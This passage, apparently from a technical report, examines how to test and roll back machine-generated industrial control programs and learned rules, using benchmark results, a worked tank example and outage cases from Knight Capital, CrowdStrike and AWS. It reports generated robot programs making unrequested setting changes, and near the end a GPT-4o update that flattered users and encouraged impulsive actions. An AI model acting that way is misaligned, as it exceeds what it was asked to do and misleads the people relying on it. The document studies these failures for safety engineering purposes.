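### Checks on what changed

A stricter check compares the new program with the old one and with the request. Fares and Herbold built one for their robot programs. It detects extra or missing instructions, unrequested changes to settings, and names that break the company's conventions. In a few cases with long position names, the model altered other settings, often the robot's velocity, to match the name. A compiler would accept such a change, and a reviewer could easily overlook it.

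The study's high success rates depend on the checker more than they appear to, because Fares and Herbold counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed. With English instructions, the model got all ten attempts right for only 74% of the changes to an argument, 40% of the inserted instructions and 53% of the reversed routines. Without a checker to discard bad attempts, a company would have to rely on the model's first attempt.

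Retrying until something passes also changes which faults remain. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts are right, 38% contain a fault the checker detects, and 2% contain one it cannot detect. Of every 100 attempts, 62 pass and two of those are faulty, so the fault rate falls from 40% among all attempts to about 3% among those that pass. But the checker cannot detect any of the remaining faults, so running it again will not find them.

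The tank's 95% proposal would pass this kind of check, because the request was to change one number and only that number changed. Engineers could add a rule that rejects any closing level above 94%, but they would need to know the inflow and the valve time to calculate that limit.

Researchers can also compare a generated program with an expert's version. Koziolek and colleagues did this for *Spec2Control* in October 2025, using GPT-5 and 65 test cases from written descriptions of ten realistic but non-proprietary plants. In the main control scheme, 98.6% of connections were correct. The score excludes what the researchers call "glue logic" (the timers, arithmetic and true-or-false conditions around the main blocks) because engineers can write it in many valid ways. The researchers also say this logic is particularly hard to check.

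Alarm settings were wrong in 5 of 173 cases because the model had either missed a value in the description or supplied one that was not there. Code with an invented alarm level still compiles, and only someone who reads the description or knows the plant can recognize that the level was invented.

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that an engineer takes a median of 43 minutes to check and correct the meaning of one section's logic. They exclude this time from their main estimate, a 94–96% saving in labour, because handwritten logic needs the same check. If the time is counted for both generated and handwritten logic, their estimates give a saving of 63–72%, and checking and correcting make up about 90% of the engineers' remaining work.

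### Simulation

In *PLCWorld*, Kim and colleagues tested whether programs could do their job in a simulated plant. In each cycle, the program reads the simulated sensors and sets its outputs. The equipment then responds, and its new state determines the next readings. The 100 tasks involve positioning machinery or handling workpieces. Each runs under several conditions within a stated range, such as a faster or slower gripper, for a total of 473 cases. The simulator checks separately whether the program completed the task and whether it broke a safety constraint, for example by moving equipment into a space that was not clear.

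One of their examples shows why the test has to include the equipment. A program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. The steps are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece.

Six language models each wrote three programs per task, without tools or a chance to correct them.

| Model | Task completed | Completed with no safety violation | Failed or unsafe, among cases that passed a format check |
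|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 57% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 48% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38% | 35% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 88% |

GPT-5.5 completed 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment or space. In the hard positioning tasks, its programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of the cases that ran. Across all tasks, they completed 16 cases but broke a constraint on the way, so a test of only the final position would have passed them.

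The format check in the last column covers a program's structure, inputs and outputs, but does not compile it. Kim and colleagues report results for compiled code from their adapted versions of two published systems, both using GPT-5.5. A compiler accepted 99 of the 100 programs from the *LLM4PLC* version, so this check could hardly separate good programs from bad ones. In 208 of the 469 cases that used those programs (44%), the program failed the task, broke a safety constraint or both. For the *AutoPLC* version, the figure was 179 of 452 cases (40%).

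The extra checking in these systems did not reliably help. Four published systems, adapted to the benchmark, completed between 53% and 63% of cases, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 alone in the matching run. None of the differences was statistically clear. The adaptations may have weakened the systems, since the adapted *LLM4PLC*, for instance, ran without the engineer's feedback.

Doubling the time allowed for finishing a task raised the success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points for any model or system, so the programs were not failing merely because they were slow.

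These failure rates will date quickly, since the success rate rose from 2% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 63% with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The benchmark's tasks are synthetic, and nobody has compared its simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. The simulator ignores contact forces and bending, so a program could pass and still drop a heavy part. The percentages still show that compilation is poor evidence of correct control, but they do not predict how often a real plant would have trouble.

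A simulation can find a fault only under conditions that trigger it. To test their simulator, Kim and colleagues wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs and ran them 739 times under various conditions. The simulator caught every faulty program at least once, but in 16 runs the intended fault did not appear, so a plant that tested only under those conditions would have approved a faulty program.

The simulation that Luna Rueda and colleagues used for tuning is narrower. It raises and lowers one target or disturbance at a time, so it never combines a sudden drop in inlet temperature with a surge in flow. The workflow also designs, tunes and scores the controller on the same model of the preheater. This keeps the comparison fair, but the test cannot reveal errors in the model because they affect the design and the test alike.

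### The real controller with a simulated plant

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the actual controller to a simulated plant. The test can expose faults that depend on the controller itself, such as a program that cannot finish within one cycle or an input with the wrong scale.

The software that runs a program can affect the results. Kim and colleagues ran 1,205 generated programs on two implementations of the control language, with the same simulated plant. The detailed records differed in 18 of 5,570 cases. A conversion between milliseconds and seconds caused 13 of the differences. In the other five cases, a number grew too large to store. One implementation treated this as an error, while the other let the number wrap round to the opposite end of its range.

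None of the 18 differences changed the verdict on success or safety, though one might on another machine. For example, if the tank's program stored the volume in litres as a 16-bit integer, the reading could jump from 32,767 to −32,768, and a nearly full tank would look empty. A test on the same make of controller, with the same version of its internal software, would reveal this, but a simulation on a laptop might not.

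The valve in such a test is still simulated and closes in whatever time the engineers entered. Physical test rigs have real moving parts, which can reveal faults in timing and sequence. Fakih and colleagues tried their programs on one such rig, a small model factory. But a new rig lacks the wear of a plant that has run for fifteen years.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover far more situations than any set of trial runs. The usual method for control programs is model checking, in which software explores every state that a mathematical model can reach. The check may prove that a stated property always holds, produce a sequence of events that breaks it, or run out of time.

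For the tank, the property is "the level never exceeds 100%". Let *c* be the level at which the valves start to close, *r* the fastest inflow in points a second, and *T* the longest time in seconds that the valves take to close. If the level starts below *c*, it can never rise above *c* + *rT*. The property therefore holds whenever

*c* + *rT* ≤ 100.

Suppose the engineers set *T* to 8 seconds, the manufacturer's figure for new valves. With a closing level of 95% and an inflow of 0.5 percentage points per second, the highest possible peak is 95 + 0.5 × 8 = 99%. The proposal passes, and the proof covers every filling at every inflow up to 0.5, including combinations no one would have thought to simulate.

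But the tank's valves are worn and take 12 seconds to close, so the level peaks at 95 + 0.5 × 12 = 101% and the tank overflows. The proof is mathematically correct, but it shows only that the tank is safe if the valves close within 8 seconds.

The same formula shows how much wear the rule can tolerate. At 95%, the valves must close within ten seconds, or nine if the controller reads the level only once a second, because it may then react a second late. A fitter can check the closing time with a stopwatch, which is much easier than checking directly whether the tank could overflow, but the proof is useful only if someone does this check.

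A proof about the program alone would be weaker. Software can prove that the program commands the valves to close whenever the sensor reads 95% or more. But the program would send that command even if the valves were worn or missing, so the proof cannot rule out an overflow.

In the version of *LLM4PLC* that Kim and colleagues tested, the formal check applies to a model of the plan that the language model wrote, not to the finished code, so a sound plan can still lead to a faulty program. In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked the code itself. Their system produced verifiable code for about two-thirds of the easy tasks in their benchmark and just over two-fifths of the medium ones. *AutoPLC* reported a pass rate of 78%, or 18 tasks, on the same 23-task benchmark.

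*PLCWorld* provided a harder test. Kim and colleagues rebuilt *Agents4PLC* from its paper because the software release they used was incomplete, and they limited each verification attempt to two minutes. All the properties passed for 11 of the 100 tasks, and verification ran out of time for 69. In another 14, a program broke a property. In the remaining six, the checks were vacuous, meaning that a property held only because the situation it described never arose.

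The 11 verified programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases in the simulated plant, with no safety violations. The 14 that broke a property did equally well, succeeding in 49 of 53 cases, also with no violations. These results show that a check can fail because of a badly written property as well as a bad program, since a language model writes both in this system. They do not show that verification was useless, because the two groups had different tasks.

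All three failures in the verified group came from one program. It had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signalled when the receiver had the piece. The program waited for this signal before opening the gripper, but in the plant the signal could come only after the gripper had opened, so the program waited forever.

The formal check missed the fault for two reasons. Its properties repeated the program's mistake of reading the signal as a sign that the receiver was ready, so agreement between the two was poor evidence that the program was correct. The check also had no model of the plant and let the signal take any value at any time, so nothing in it linked the signal to the gripper.

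Formal verification and simulation should be used together. A proof covers many more situations than a test run, but the run may reveal that the proof was about the wrong thing. *SemaPLC* (2026) combines formal checks with tests of the running program.

### Testing assumptions on live data

Unlike the other methods, shadow mode uses current data from the real plant. It can reveal missing readings, noisy sensors and absurd commands from a learned policy, but not the overflow that the tank's new rule would cause.

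Engineers can also use live data to test the simulator, not just the rule. Suppose the tank's simulator uses a valve time of 8 seconds. On a quiet day, with an inflow of 0.2 points a second and the current 90% rule, it predicts a peak of 90 + 0.2 × 8 = 91.6%, but the sensor records 92.4%. At 0.2 points a second, the difference of 0.8 points means the valves took 4 seconds longer than the simulator's 8.

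An ordinary filling, far from overflow, is therefore enough to reveal the worn valves. The plant would not need a new trial, because its records already contain hundreds of such peaks. If a simulator cannot reproduce what the old rule did, there is little reason to trust its prediction for the new rule.

This check can test only assumptions that affect ordinary operation. If the valves slow down only against the pressure of full inflow, fillings at lower inflow will not reveal it. If a level sensor always reads two points low, the measured *rise* after the closing command is still correct, so the comparison gives the right valve time but misses the error in the level. Past records also cannot show the effects of pumps that the plant will install next month.

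### Rules that keep learning

Each of these results applies to one version of a rule and one state of the plant. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling policy every day. If one version of such a policy went through a two-week shadow trial, it would be 14 retrainings out of date by the end.

One proof based on the tank's formula can cover every closing level up to 94%, and so could one review of the tank's limits. A large neural network has no comparable formula, so engineers have to test each version.

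The simplest way to validate a model that keeps learning is to separate learning from control. One copy of the model keeps learning, while a frozen copy runs the plant. At intervals, the engineers freeze a new copy, test it, and let it take over only if it passes. The plant then always runs a tested version, though one that is slightly out of date. If the model must change while it is in control, the engineers can validate only the way it learns and the limits on its output, such as a runtime guard.

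The tests must include conditions that the recent data lack. A model that learns from three dry months may gradually lose its ability to handle full inflow, so engineers need a permanent set of rare test cases kept out of the training data.

Frequent updates also require better tests. Suppose one new version in ten is faulty, and the tests miss 5% of faulty versions. With one update a year, a faulty version gets through about once in 200 years. With an update every night, about 1.8 get through each year. To keep the yearly risk as low as it was with annual updates, the tests would have to miss a share of faulty versions 365 times smaller.

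Changes to the plant can also invalidate old results, even if the rule stays the same. Luna Rueda and colleagues argue that engineers cannot treat a control system as a one-time product when they rearrange plants, because a new layout may require different settings or different pairings of valves and measurements. Their workflow runs the original and tuned controllers through the same series of events and records both results. Engineers could repeat this comparison after every change to the plant, but they would have to update the model first, or they would be testing the new controller against the old plant.

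### Faults for tests and faults for people

Tests are better than people at exact, repetitive work. Software can compare every line of two programs and detect a changed velocity, with the same accuracy on the thousandth program as on the first. Tests are also better at following overlapping events. The hard tasks in *PLCWorld* use an average of 57 input and output signals for material handling and 128 for positioning. A reviewer tracing by hand how two jobs share one lift would probably miss some of the combinations in which they collide, while a simulator can run the program through a great many of them.

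A test needs input from someone who knows the plant wherever it would otherwise rest on an unchecked assumption. For example, someone who had watched the receiver at work would know that its signal means "received", not "ready", but a test will include that fact only if a person adds it.

The way Kim and colleagues used their own experts supports this division of work. Four practitioners with experience of industrial control reviewed the 100 task descriptions without seeing the reference programs, and their comments led to revisions of 18 descriptions. One description, for example, left unclear whether the job was finished only when packages had physically arrived and the handling equipment had returned. A program written to the original wording could have passed every check and stopped too early.

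This suggests that a reviewer whose queue grows with every proposal could better spend the time checking the properties and assumptions behind the tests. These change only when the plant does, even though programs and setpoints may change nightly. For the tank, there are perhaps five to check: the fastest inflow, the slowest valve time, the error of the level sensor, the controller's cycle time and the level that must never be exceeded. An engineer and the fitter could check all five in an afternoon, and every later proposal would benefit. They would need to check them again after any work on the pumps, valves or sensor, and whenever the recorded peaks drifted from the predicted ones.

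## When a bad change can be undone

Tests before release will miss some faults, so anyone who wants to drop human approval has to rely on rollback. If software can restore the old rule within a minute, a faulty one may do little damage, depending on what has to be undone and how quickly the harm occurs.

Undoing a change can mean restoring the old rule, restoring the system's earlier state, moving the system to a safe state, or repairing harm. The table applies each meaning to the invented tank with its 95% rule and to the bank that monitors payments, as if the bank had adopted the $30,000 alert threshold that its head of compliance refused.

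| | Tank | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old rule | Set the closing level back to 90% | Set the threshold back to $20,000 |
| Restore the system's state | Drain the tank to its usual level and put back any stored values the change overwrote | Run the payments made in the meantime through the old threshold, so that the missing alerts appear |
| Move to a safe state | Shut the inflow | Hold large payments to new payees abroad until investigators catch up |
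| Repair the harm | Clean up the spill and treat anyone it injured | Report the missed cases and try to recover the money |

Any of these can succeed while the others fail. An operator who shuts the inflow in time prevents a spill, but the 95% rule is still in the controller for the next filling. An engineer who restores the 90% rule after an overflow has fixed the controller, but the floor is already flooded. The bank can reset its threshold in a minute, but it may never recover the money that left in the meantime.

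### The time available

Reversal prevents harm only if

detection time + decision time + reversal time < time to harm.

Reversal time has to include the time the equipment takes to respond. The old rule would have started closing the valves when the tank's level reached 90%. At full inflow, the level rises from there to the brim in 20 seconds, and the valves take 12 seconds to close. That leaves less than eight seconds to notice that the valves have not moved, decide to act and load the old rule.

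When the level reaches 95%, it is ten seconds from the brim. Even an instant rollback is useless by then, because the old rule would only send the valves the command they already have. A rollback that takes a minute therefore protects only the next filling. The current one needs other protection, such as a separate high-level trip, which shuts off the inflow when the level passes a fixed point.

Engineers who design such devices use a version of the same condition. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines the available time in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts instead from when the device trips, because nobody may know when the failure began. For example, the tank's runtime guard starts to close the valves at 93%, which leaves it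 14 seconds. An engineer who counted from 90% would think it had 20 seconds.

The guard's valves take up 12 of those 14 seconds. A common rule of thumb, which Dearden considers somewhat arbitrary, is that a safety device should respond in less than half the available time. To meet it with valves this slow, the guard would have to trip below 88%, which would interrupt every ordinary filling. A better design is a separate shut-off valve with its own level sensor that trips at 97% and responds in under three seconds. It would keep the level below 98.5% at full inflow, and it would never trip under the 90% rule, because the level then peaks at 96%.

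Response times also grow as equipment ages. Dearden suggests assuming that they grow 2% a year for valves in clean service and, until tests give a better figure, about 7% a year where deposits or corrosion are likely. Ignoring any delay in the sensor and controller, the guard's response time would grow from 12 seconds to 14 in less than eight years at the lower rate and in just over two at the higher one. After that, the guard could no longer prevent an overflow at full inflow.

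Some harm builds up gradually. If a faulty cooling rule wastes electricity every hour, even a late rollback prevents further waste. For such harm, the useful question is how much damage the organisation can accept before the rollback takes effect.

Detection is often the slowest part of undoing a bad change. Brooker (2022) points out that waiting between steps of a software release helps only if problems become visible during the wait. With the 97% stop threshold from the tank's staged release, the fault would show at the first ordinary filling, leaving time for even a slow rollback.

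### Knight Capital, August 2012

The next three failures are relevant even though machine learning caused none of them, because the obstacles to restoring an old version on a server or controller are the same whether a person or a model wrote the new one.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is a settled order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight began installing new code in stages on the eight servers of its order router on 27 July 2012. The router splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician did not install the code on the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

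The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but on the eighth the marker started Power Peg. A change in 2005 had disabled the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, so Power Peg kept sending more orders. The router made over four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

The technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well, which made matters worse.

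Knight had restored the old code, which was no longer harmless because incoming orders now carried the marker. Presumably none had before that morning. The safe response was to disconnect the router from the market, but the firm had no procedure for halting it and no guidance on when to disconnect. Disconnecting would have stopped new trades, but it would not have removed the unwanted shares Knight already held, on which it lost more than $460 million.

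From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost 90 minutes to stop the router at little cost. After the open, the loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

The case also supports review before release. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the event. Releasing the code in stages did not help, because the orders that exposed the fault arrived only after the last stage.

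### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the core of Windows and receives frequent files of new detection rules. Engineers write these rules, which are separate from the product's machine-learning models, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). On 19 July 2024, a new file contained a rule that checked a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. The tests and four previous releases had not revealed the mismatch because earlier rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st place. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

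CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, which protected every machine that had not yet received it. A machine that had already crashed had to restart, connect and download the corrected file before the faulty one crashed it again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network because it connects much faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine still crashed, somebody usually had to repair it by hand, and an encrypted disk might need a recovery key first.

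Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Fortune (2024) reported grounded flights and disruption to banks, hospitals and retailers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but recovery took ten days. The company introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

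A machine that received the file could crash almost at once, so no central rollback could have been fast enough to prevent this. A local rollback might have restored the machine much sooner, because a machine that kept the previous file and returned to it after a failed start would not have needed the network. UN Regulation 156 requires something similar of cars.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, but not these files. A similar gap was behind Cloudflare's outages the following year. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to use canary releases for the files and to test rolling them back.

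### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with what was in effect an accidental rollback in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Software updates DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One program regularly writes a plan of where to send traffic, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans.

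AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region explains the failure. Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but only once, before it started work. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in the region, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan there, and the slow one overwrote that plan with its outdated one. The faster Enactor then ran a routine clean-up of old plans, which deleted the plan now in use.

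The deletion removed every machine's address from the entry. It also left the records so inconsistent that no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair them. They identified the source of the outage within 50 minutes, but some of their internal tools also depended on the failed service and had to be fixed first. The addresses were correct again after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

Correcting the addresses did not restore the rest of the system. During the outage, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost its registrations for them. It then had so many to renew at once that the attempts expired before they finished and had to be restarted. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so engineers cautiously reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

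AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. Such a system has to check that a version is the right one at the moment the version takes effect, and its clean-up should never delete the version in use. The same precautions would apply to a plant that stores a new closing level every night and deletes old ones to save space.

### What a working rollback needs

To undo a change, engineers have to keep the old program together with the data and settings it worked with, all under one version number. Suppose that when the tank's engineers installed the 95% rule, they also changed the level sensor to report a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of a percentage. If they later restored only the old program, which closes the valves at a reading of 90, the valves would never close because the sensor's readings would not go above 1.

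The old version must also be compatible with the current system. Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at AWS, writes that the most common obstacle to rollback there is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For instance, if a new version compresses the files it saves, the old version cannot read them.

Changing a single number can have the same effect. In one of Pokkunuri's examples, two servers exchange a signal every five seconds to show that they are working, and a server that receives no signal in that time closes the connection. If an update changes the interval to ten seconds, servers running the old version keep disconnecting from those running the new one while both are in use. This can happen during the release or a rollback, and Pokkunuri warns that such faults are hard to find by reading the code.

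His solution is to divide the change into two releases. The first lets every server accept the new interval or file format while still using the old one. Engineers usually wait a few days and check that every server has the first release, then deploy the second, which puts the new interval or format into use. They can safely reverse whichever release is the latest. But once servers have written data in the new format, they cannot go back to the version before both releases. Anyone who promises that a change is reversible should therefore state how far back the system can go, and for how long.

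Rehearsing a release and its rollback reveals incompatibilities that nobody predicted. Pokkunuri describes a test in which engineers install the new version on about half the machines, then on the rest, and then reverse the release, all under simulated traffic. An earlier test environment had only one server for each service, so it missed the faults that occur when two versions run together. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on DynamoDB which reports that tests often leave out the rollback procedure, and that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release.

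The organisation has to choose the trigger for a rollback before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the new rule running. At Knight, senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the monitoring screen did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. For the tank, the same 97% threshold could be the written trigger.

The person who sees the trigger needs the authority to act without asking permission. If an operator has to telephone a manager who takes five minutes to answer, the decision takes at least five minutes. The operator also has to keep that authority after acting on a false alarm, or they will wait a little longer the next time.

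The means of undoing a change should not depend on the system that has failed. CrowdStrike's correction had to reach software that was crashing, and AWS's engineers had to fix their tools before they could finish the repair. For the tank, a hard-wired button that closes the valves is more reliable than a command sent through the controller running the faulty program. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology advises falling back on conventional automation or manual operation, which requires a path that does not depend on the failed system.

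Finally, someone has to record which version was withdrawn, when, by whom and why. AWS advises teams to compare the withdrawn release with the restored one, and to consider rolling back the withdrawn one at other sites that could be affected but have not yet shown harm. The record is more important when a model writes the rules. If extra capacity still improves an optimiser's score, the optimiser will propose 95% again the next night unless somebody uses the record to add a constraint or a test.

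### Whether software may start a rollback

A person can't reliably respond within the eight seconds available for the tank, so software has to start the reversal. This should be acceptable even to someone who wants a person to approve every change, because the software returns to a rule that a person has already reviewed.

But the reviewer approved the old rule for the conditions at that time. Suppose new pumps have doubled the inflow, and an engineer has lowered the closing level from 90% to 85% to keep the tank from overflowing. The monitoring software is set to restore the previous rule if the tank holds noticeably less liquid than before. After a few fillings it restores the 90% rule, and the tank overflows at the next full inflow.

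A reversal is itself a change to the current system, so it needs the same check as any other change, which is whether the rule works in the plant as it is today. Knight's staff did not check this, and an automatic rollback that checks only whether an earlier version exists would not either.

Automatic protection can also respond to false signals. Later in the AWS outage, health checks on the company's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, failed for machines that were working properly. Software repeatedly removed those machines from service and restored them when a check succeeded. This overloaded the checking system and led to more automatic removals. Engineers switched off part of the automation to bring the healthy machines back. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way.

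Automatic rollback needs a similar limit. Software could reverse a change once, then keep the old rule in place and alert a person. Otherwise a model could raise the closing level every night and a monitor could lower it every morning for weeks before anyone noticed.

Having software move a system to a safe state is usually less risky than having it restore an old rule. Shutting off a tank's inflow is safe whichever pumps the plant has, if it happens early enough, and a false alarm means one missed filling. Choosing an earlier rule requires knowing everything that has changed since. Stopping an insulin pump can cause harm, so its fallback is itself a dosing rule and needs its own validation.

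An organisation can deal with most of this by approving the reversal together with the change. The form that approves raising the tank's closing level from 90% to 91% could also allow software to restore 90% during the next 30 days, unless someone has altered the pumps, valves or sensor. Under OSHA's rule for chemical plants, once the plant's documents give 91% as the closing level, going back to 90% is arguably another change that the employer must assess first. Approving both together would avoid the need for a separate assessment before reversing the change.

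### When the rule was learned

A learned rule is harder to withdraw because the data, other models and people around it have adapted to it. One of the best-documented rollbacks of a learned model involved a chatbot, not a control rule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, reinforce their doubts and encourage impulsive actions.

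Tests before release generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

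Detection took about two days, and the full reversal took about another day. The change of instructions worked as a stopgap, as a tighter runtime guard might in a plant. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each beneficial when viewed alone, had combined to cause the fault. In such a case, withdrawing the whole version is safer than trying to remove one change. But no rollback could undo what people had already done on ChatGPT's advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that many had begun to use it for deeply personal questions.

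In a plant, retraining can also undo a rollback. Luo and colleagues' cooling policy was retrained every day. If engineers restored Monday's version of such a policy on Thursday but left the retraining on, Friday's version would be trained on the same records that had produced Thursday's faulty one. They have to pause the retraining and decide which records to keep. Discarding everything since Monday would be simple, but it might remove the season's only record of a full inflow.

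The restored version may itself be out of date. If the plant withdrew it three months ago, it has not been updated since, and the valves may have slowed or the raw materials may have changed. Engineers should test it against recent conditions before they assume it works.

Other models may depend on the version that a rollback removes. Suppose the tank ran for months with a closing level of 92% and a peak of 98%. During that time, a second model, which schedules deliveries, learned to send enough liquid to reach that peak. After a rollback to 90%, the tank takes two percentage points less at each full filling, and the surplus backs up in the vessel upstream. Neither model is faulty by itself. The plant has to roll back both models or test the old rule with the current scheduler.

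Operators also adapt to a changed rule. An operator who for months has watched the valves start to close at 92% may mistake a start at 90% for a malfunction and override it. The plant should therefore tell operators about a rollback as carefully as it told them about the original change.

A model that learns continuously has no earlier version to restore unless engineers save copies. Even then, they may not know which copy to choose, because a fault that develops gradually has no obvious starting date. If they have a copy from each of the last 40 nights, they can run the middle one on a fixed set of test cases, discard the half that cannot contain the first bad version, and repeat. About six tests will find the first bad version, provided the fault persisted once it appeared and the test cases can detect it.
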